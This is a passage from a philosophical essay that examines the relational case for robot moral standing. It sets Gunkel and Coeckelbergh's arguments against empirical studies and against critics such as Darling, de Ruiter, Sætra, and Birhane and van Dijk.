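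This doesn't show that people regard the two as equally bad. The researchers left out 39 participants who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before. With those people included, abuse of the robot looked slightly more acceptable, though the difference was still not quite significant. Nobody told participants whether the robot could feel anything, and they may have been condemning the bullies' conduct, whoever the victim was.

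Bartneck and Keijsers think it more likely that participants saw the robot as humanlike. In two further clips the victim fights back, and participants found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99). The researchers reason that if people judged only the behaviour, these ratings should have matched too. But the same result also counts against their explanation, because someone who saw the robot as like a human victim would presumably let it defend itself. Someone who objects to bullying as such can condemn the bullies and still see no reason why a machine should hit them.

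### Sentience or relationship?

None of these experiments tests the relational approach directly, because none varies the relationship between the person and the robot. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) collected two papers from 2021 that come closer. In one of them, Gabriel Lima and colleagues drew on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh to ask whether interacting with art made by an AI system would raise the moral standing people gave the system. They found no significant effect. But looking at a machine's pictures is a very limited relationship, so this result need not trouble supporters of the relational approach.

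In the other paper, Jaime Banks studied how people imagine robots as moral patients. As Estrella (2024) explains, participants watched an introductory video of a mechanical, humanoid or spider-like robot called Ray, then made up stories about how people might treat Ray rightly or wrongly. They had little trouble doing so. The idea of wronging a robot evidently makes sense to people, but Banks had asked them to imagine it, and they could do that without believing that robots can actually be wronged.

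More recent work suggests that many people keep their feelings separate from their moral views. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people a video of someone mistreating one of three robots. Participants were angrier when the robot was humanoid or two-legged than when it was spider-like, by a little over half a standard deviation, even though the spider-like robot was damaged most. People pulled its legs off but kicked and laughed at the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's shape.

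In the written answers, one participant who saw the spider called the treatment morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Others who had watched the more humanlike robots criticised the people in the video, and one asked whether someone who bullies a machine would also bully a child. Several wanted robots to have legal protection only if they become sentient. All these people responded as Gunkel describes, but the first did not think the robot had any claim on them, the second group worried about human character, and the third applied the properties approach.

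Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, allows for people like the second group. Someone who doesn't believe an AI is sentient may still refuse to harm it, because doing so simply seems wrong or because they think only a bad person would do it. This fits what Küster and colleagues found, that concern for a robot and belief in its consciousness don't always go together.

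But belief in sentience does make a difference. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient raised moral consideration for AI more than calling it autonomous did. According to the review of earlier research in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people give more moral consideration to AI systems with subjective experience than to AI in general, but the increase is smaller than one might expect.

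This counts against the view that inner properties play no part in how people assign moral standing, but it doesn't settle whether relationships matter more. Pauketat and colleagues compared one property with another and did not test relationships. A fair test would vary both, perhaps by letting people live with a robot for some months and giving only half of them reason to think it could feel.

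## Can people's responses give a robot moral standing?

A soldier's grief for a robot is a fact about the soldier, and it doesn't establish that anyone owes the robot anything without a further premise about what people ought to do. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century when he observed that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. The soldier's grief would still give people a duty if they ought to respect whatever others mourn, but that principle needs its own defence, and the resulting duty looks like a duty to the soldier.

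Gunkel and Coeckelbergh adapt Hume's point. They write that Western ethics usually derives an "ought" from a prior "is", and that their own account reverses this by putting the response to a being before the properties that justify it. This is a little unfair to the properties approach, which doesn't rely on facts alone. It starts from a moral claim, that a property such as sentience is enough for moral status. The reversal also doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought", because the fact that people have already responded to a being as someone doesn't show that they responded well.

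### Darling's argument

Kate Darling, the robot ethicist whom Gunkel criticises, does offer moral grounds for society to protect sociable robots. She says that cruelty to them feels wrong to many people and may make those who practise it more callous. As Gunkel explained to the Sentience Institute, she adapts Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that people had no duties to a dog, but that a man who mistreats one damages his own character and sets a bad example, which indirectly harms other people.

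Few people would dispute that we ought not to become callous. The premise that kicking robots makes people more callous is weaker. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that people once feared cinema audiences would lose themselves in stories, but that audiences figured it out. If people can cry over a character without being harmed, perhaps they can also kick a robot without becoming crueller to dogs.

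In "The Other Question," Gunkel objects that feelings about robots vary and that Darling protects robots only for the sake of human beings. The variation is a real problem but a common one, since legislatures often act on widely shared feelings that some citizens lack. Darling can accept the second point, which is a defect only for someone who wants to establish duties to the robots themselves.

Opponents of robot rights can also accept much of her argument. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, use Milgram's obedience studies as an example. One participant later checked the death notices in a local newspaper because he feared he had killed the man he was told to shock. The man was an actor and felt nothing, so the experiment harmed the participants but not him. Birhane and van Dijk think a robot is in the actor's position. Someone who plays at owning a slave may become a worse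 person, and society may have reason to discourage the game, but nobody has wronged the robot.

### The encounter

Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas to make a stronger claim. On the Machine Ethics podcast, he said that people are already among others, who call for a response before anyone has sorted them into "who" and "what". Even walking past a beggar is a response. For Levinas, ethics therefore comes before ontology, the study of what things are. Levinas was thinking of human beings, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals, rivers and robots.

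If this works, it gives Gunkel the premise he needs. The obligation would come from the encounter rather than from anyone's affection, so it wouldn't matter that some viewers laugh when a robot falls over. The robot would also have a claim of its own. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, the study of AI-made art, Lima and colleagues (2021) call this a direct argument for robot rights. They contrast it with Coeckelbergh's indirect argument, which holds that robots matter because humans, who matter in themselves, value them.

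People can have obligations before they know what they are dealing with. A driver who sees a shape under a blanket in the road must brake because it might be a child, even if it turns out to be a sack of leaves. Once the wind lifts the blanket and she sees the leaves, she owes the sack nothing. The soldiers already know what a bomb-disposal robot is, so they are in the driver's position after she has seen the leaves.

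Gunkel could reply that we never find out what a robot really is, since on his view people only ever know how a thing appears to them. But this applies equally to a sack of leaves or a hammer, so if ignorance of that kind creates obligations, it creates them to everything.

The word "respond" is also ambiguous. Anyone who meets a boulder on a path has to respond to it, by climbing over it or going round, but nobody thinks she wrongs the boulder if she chooses badly. Levinas means something much stronger, a response to an appeal that a person can fail to answer. Gunkel has to show that robots make such an appeal, because the grief and the naming are evidence only that people feel as if robots do.

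### Rivers and other people

In his interviews, Gunkel often gives a different, more modest argument that sounds much like Darling's. He said on the Machine Ethics podcast that people protect a river because of what a dam does to the ecosystem and to those who live by the water, even though the river itself feels nothing. He expects robots to be more like rivers than animals. He said that even "dumb objects" might need rights because of "what it might do to us" if they had none. He would rather ask why we need robots to have rights than why robots need them.

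This is an indirect argument. Darling worries about people's characters and Gunkel about their laws and communities, but in both cases the robot gets protection because of its effects on others. Gunkel (2020) gives an even clearer example in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*. Two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, have proposed giving household robots such as Alexa a right to privacy in order to protect the family's data.

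Gunkel has also moved closer to Darling on anthropomorphism. In "The Other Question" he faults her for relying so much on it. On the podcast, where his examples were HitchBOT and Spot, he called it "a feature to be managed, not a bug to be eliminated". These statements are compatible, since he can consider anthropomorphism normal and still refuse to base a moral theory on it. But managing it requires knowing when it leads people astray, and Gunkel doesn't give a test for that, whereas Darling looks at whether it makes people kinder or crueller.

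Perhaps Gunkel means the river example to apply to law and Levinas to apply to morality. A legislature can give rights to anything for any reason, which would explain why he told the Sentience Institute that the place of robots in moral and legal systems is "entirely ours to decide". But that statement includes moral systems. If encountering a robot obliges people to do something in particular before they decide anything, its place in morality is not entirely theirs to decide.

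### The grandfather's dogs

Gunkel's best example of a change in standing is about dogs. His grandfather raised German shorthaired pointers for hunting, thought of them as tools, and shot any that wouldn't hunt. Gunkel has a dog of the same breed, but he "adopted" it, and his vet calls him a "pet parent". He said on the podcast that people's relationship to dogs has changed even though dogs themselves have not. He expects something similar to happen with robots before any great advance in the machines, because users will bring them into their lives in ways the designers never planned.

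If the dog's standing changed, and not only people's recognition of it, then the grandfather's dog had little or no standing, and shooting it did the dog no wrong. Gunkel says that the shooting now seems barbaric but was "completely reasonable and logical" at the time. That is fine as a description of how it seemed to his grandfather, but it is very hard to believe as a verdict on the shooting, since a bullet hurt a dog then as much as it would now.

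If the grandfather instead wronged the dog without realizing it, then the dog had moral standing even though everyone around it treated it as a tool. Something other than their treatment must have given it that standing, and the obvious candidate is that it could suffer and wanted to live. This is the properties approach, which gives no reason to grant moral standing to a robot that wants nothing.

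Gunkel can draw on Levinas to reply that the dog faced the grandfather and made its appeal, and the grandfather failed to respond. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need a reply like this anyway, because they criticise industrial farming for turning animals into raw material. Most people relate to factory-farmed pigs only by eating them, so if actual relations settled moral standing, the pigs would have none. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that such practices "deface" animals, which implies that the pig had a face beforehand.

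But if Gunkel takes this way out, he can no longer treat attachment as evidence on its own. If the dog had its claim whatever people felt about it, then whether the robot has a claim doesn't depend on people's feelings either. Attachment could at most be a sign that someone had noticed the claim, and we would need some other way to check whether the sign was reliable. The change in the treatment of dogs shows that people can come to recognise a being they used to ignore, but not that they are right whenever they start to care about something.

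### Relativism

Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas both object that if moral standing depends on relations, it seems a robot could have moral standing in one town and not in the next. In *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), Müller says the proposals to drop the is-ought distinction and make a "relational turn" are unmotivated, though he grants that uncertainty about the moral status of others is a real problem.

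Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that relativism needn't mean that anything goes. They borrow the rhetorician Robert Scott's idea that people have to set standards together and keep renewing them, and Charles Ess's idea that cultures can share a norm and apply it differently. Coeckelbergh adds that moral status, once a community has established it, is a social fact, like money, that one person can't abolish by disagreeing.

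This deals with the worry that moral status would be a matter of whim, but not the worry that a whole community may be wrong. The grandfather's neighbours presumably agreed with him about dogs, and their standard was bad even though it was stable and shared. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh rightly want to be able to criticise such practices, but a community's shared standard can't be the basis for criticising that same standard.

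On the podcast, the interviewer raised much the same worry, asking Gunkel what happens when two people respond differently to the same thing. Gunkel called this a potential problem but also an opportunity, because it starts a conversation in which people challenge each other. That may well be how moral progress happens, but it is odd that disagreement counts against Darling's view and in favour of Gunkel's. Once the conversation starts, people will also have to give reasons, and someone who wanted to change the grandfather's mind would probably have told him that the dog could feel.

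### Do relations depend on properties?

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, says that relationalism is a disguised form of the properties approach, because how people relate to something depends on what it is like. For example, people talk to Alexa because it answers. Nyholm objects that properties still affect which treatment is appropriate, whatever people notice first.

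Survey evidence supports the psychological part of Sætra's argument. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks asked non-experts about specific rights for robots, taken from international human rights documents. According to Gerdes and colleagues' summary, the answers depended largely on what people believed robots could think and feel, now or in the future.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties, only to give them a different role. In their view, moral standing depends on a being's properties as they appear to people within a relationship, a position Coeckelbergh had already set out in *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010). They then turn Sætra's charge around and suggest that the properties approach may be relationalism in camouflage, since people project properties onto beings they have already decided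 to care about.

The survey is as consistent with this reply as with Sætra's view, because it measured people's beliefs about robots, not the robots themselves. But the reply is much weaker as an answer to Nyholm. Appearances can mislead in both directions. A surgeon who cuts into a patient who is paralysed but still awake does her a terrible wrong, even though she appears to feel nothing. The natural explanation is that she is in pain. Explaining the wrong by saying that she will later appear to have been in pain reverses the order of explanation. And if appearances were enough, an engineer could raise a robot's moral standing by giving it a softer voice.

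### The human viewpoint

Gunkel faults other theories for putting human beings at the centre. Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, replies that Gunkel does so too, because he leaves moral status to be settled case by case, and a human being always assesses the case. Sætra asks whether relationalism leaves human chauvinism behind or only puts "a new dress on it".

In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take up only relativism and properties, and do not answer Barrow. They write that "humans need not be the moral reference point", but a few pages later they say that what ultimately matters is "how we interact with these technologies and perceive them". It isn't clear who "we" could be except human beings.

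They could fairly say that every theory has this problem, because people also have to judge whether a dog is in pain. But that judgement doesn't cause the dog's pain. On the properties approach, people try to detect something that exists independently of them, and they can fail, whereas on the relational approach their response helps determine the standing itself. The properties approach can straightforwardly explain why it would be wrong to torment a sentient machine that nobody liked. Such a case isn't wholly fanciful. In another survey that Gerdes and colleagues describe, Martínez and Winter asked American adults about AI systems that were stipulated to be sentient, and only about a third were likely to favour giving them legal personhood and standing.

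Barrow also complains that the approach gives too little guidance. Someone who wonders whether she may switch off her late mother's companion robot is told only that she should respond responsibly, which she probably already knew. Gunkel doesn't claim otherwise. Asked in effect whether even one particular robot should have rights, he wrote in the 2020 essay, "I honestly can't answer that question."

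Some of his sympathisers are trying to be more practical. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) compares seven frameworks for governing AI and finds that all of them treat people's encounters with AI as tool use. It proposes "relational impact assessments" and includes a sample for a companion system already on the market, but does not claim that such systems are conscious. The assessments may be a good idea, but a regulator could adopt them purely to protect lonely users, so they don't require anyone to give the machine moral standing.

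### Responses by design

In *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), Adrienne de Ruiter raises the objection that bears most directly on attachment as evidence. She points out that people are often mistaken in how they relate morally to others, and that social AI makes such mistakes more likely. Its makers design it to evoke moral responses by giving it traits and ways of interacting that would matter morally in a person or an animal. So we can't take these responses at face value, and we need some further basis for judging in which relations people are right to ascribe moral status.

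She is mainly concerned with human beings. Some philosophers want to base human moral status, too, on the practices through which people come to respect each other, and she thinks social AI poses a problem for that idea. But her reasoning applies equally to robots. If a company builds a companion that people will feel protective towards whether or not it has any claim on them, their protectiveness is no evidence that it has one, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whether or not there is a fire is no evidence of fire.

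This objection applies fully to HitchBOT. It applies only partly to the bomb-disposal robots, which weren't designed to win affection. But that removes only one source of error, since people also get attached to old vans without any help from the manufacturer.

Gunkel does not appear to have answered de Ruiter. He might say that she treats moral standing as a hidden fact that responses detect or fail to detect, and that he rejects this picture. But then he would have to accept that a company can give its customers obligations towards its products by making those products endearing enough, which he surely doesn't want. His talk of managing anthropomorphism suggests that he thinks some responses are misplaced, and de Ruiter is asking him how to tell which.

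### Does the subject distract from human welfare?

Birhane and van Dijk make a more basic objection, arguing that the whole debate is a mistake. They acknowledge that Gunkel, unlike many writers on the subject, doesn't rely on fantasies about sentient machines. But they deny that a robot is the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or refuse rights. In their view machines are parts of human life, as a cane becomes part of how a blind person feels the pavement. One of Carpenter's operators similarly called his robot an extension of his hands. People can love a car or an espresso machine, they write, and should look after things that others made with care or gave them as presents, because doing so is a way of respecting the maker or the giver.

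Birhane and van Dijk also object to Gunkel's comparison of robots with oppressed people. Gunkel often notes that people once denied rights to slaves and women, and suggests that robots may be another excluded group. Birhane and van Dijk answer that slavery was wrong because it treated human beings as instruments, and that grouping those people with actual instruments repeats the insult.

Meanwhile, they say, machines are harming people. Their examples include biased software in courts and hospitals, badly paid workers who label data, and vacuum cleaners that map their owners' homes. The example most relevant to Gunkel involves delivery robots, because he favours them as an example of a harmless robot right. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described being trapped in the road because a Starship delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. They write that asking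 about the robot's right to public space in such a case is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Gunkel seems not to have replied to them directly. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also makes the general charge of distraction, and Gunkel has answered it by saying that robot rights need not be human rights and that how the question is settled will have lasting consequences for people. On the podcast he said that taking robots seriously doesn't mean marginalising human rights. OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* adds that the objection treats research as if every hour spent on one problem were taken from another, and that deciding which problems come first is a political decision.

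These are reasonable replies to the charge of distraction, and Birhane and van Dijk offer little evidence that philosophers would otherwise be working on biased software. Even a badly timed question can have an answer. But the replies don't address the example of the ramp, which is about what a robot right would do once it existed. Gunkel could say that a sensible law would make the robot give way to a wheelchair. That is true, but the simplest way to write that law is to put the duty on the company.

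The disagreement is sharpest over corporations. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that they may be a better model for AI than animals are, since they too are artefacts, and that the law made them persons so that people could sue them. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, also think corporate rights are the closest legal parallel, but find this alarming. They argue that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights would be a "smoke screen" behind which the companies that make and run the machines could escape responsibility. Whether they are right depends on how legislators write the laws. People's fondness for robots doesn't help answer that question, though companies might use it to their advantage.
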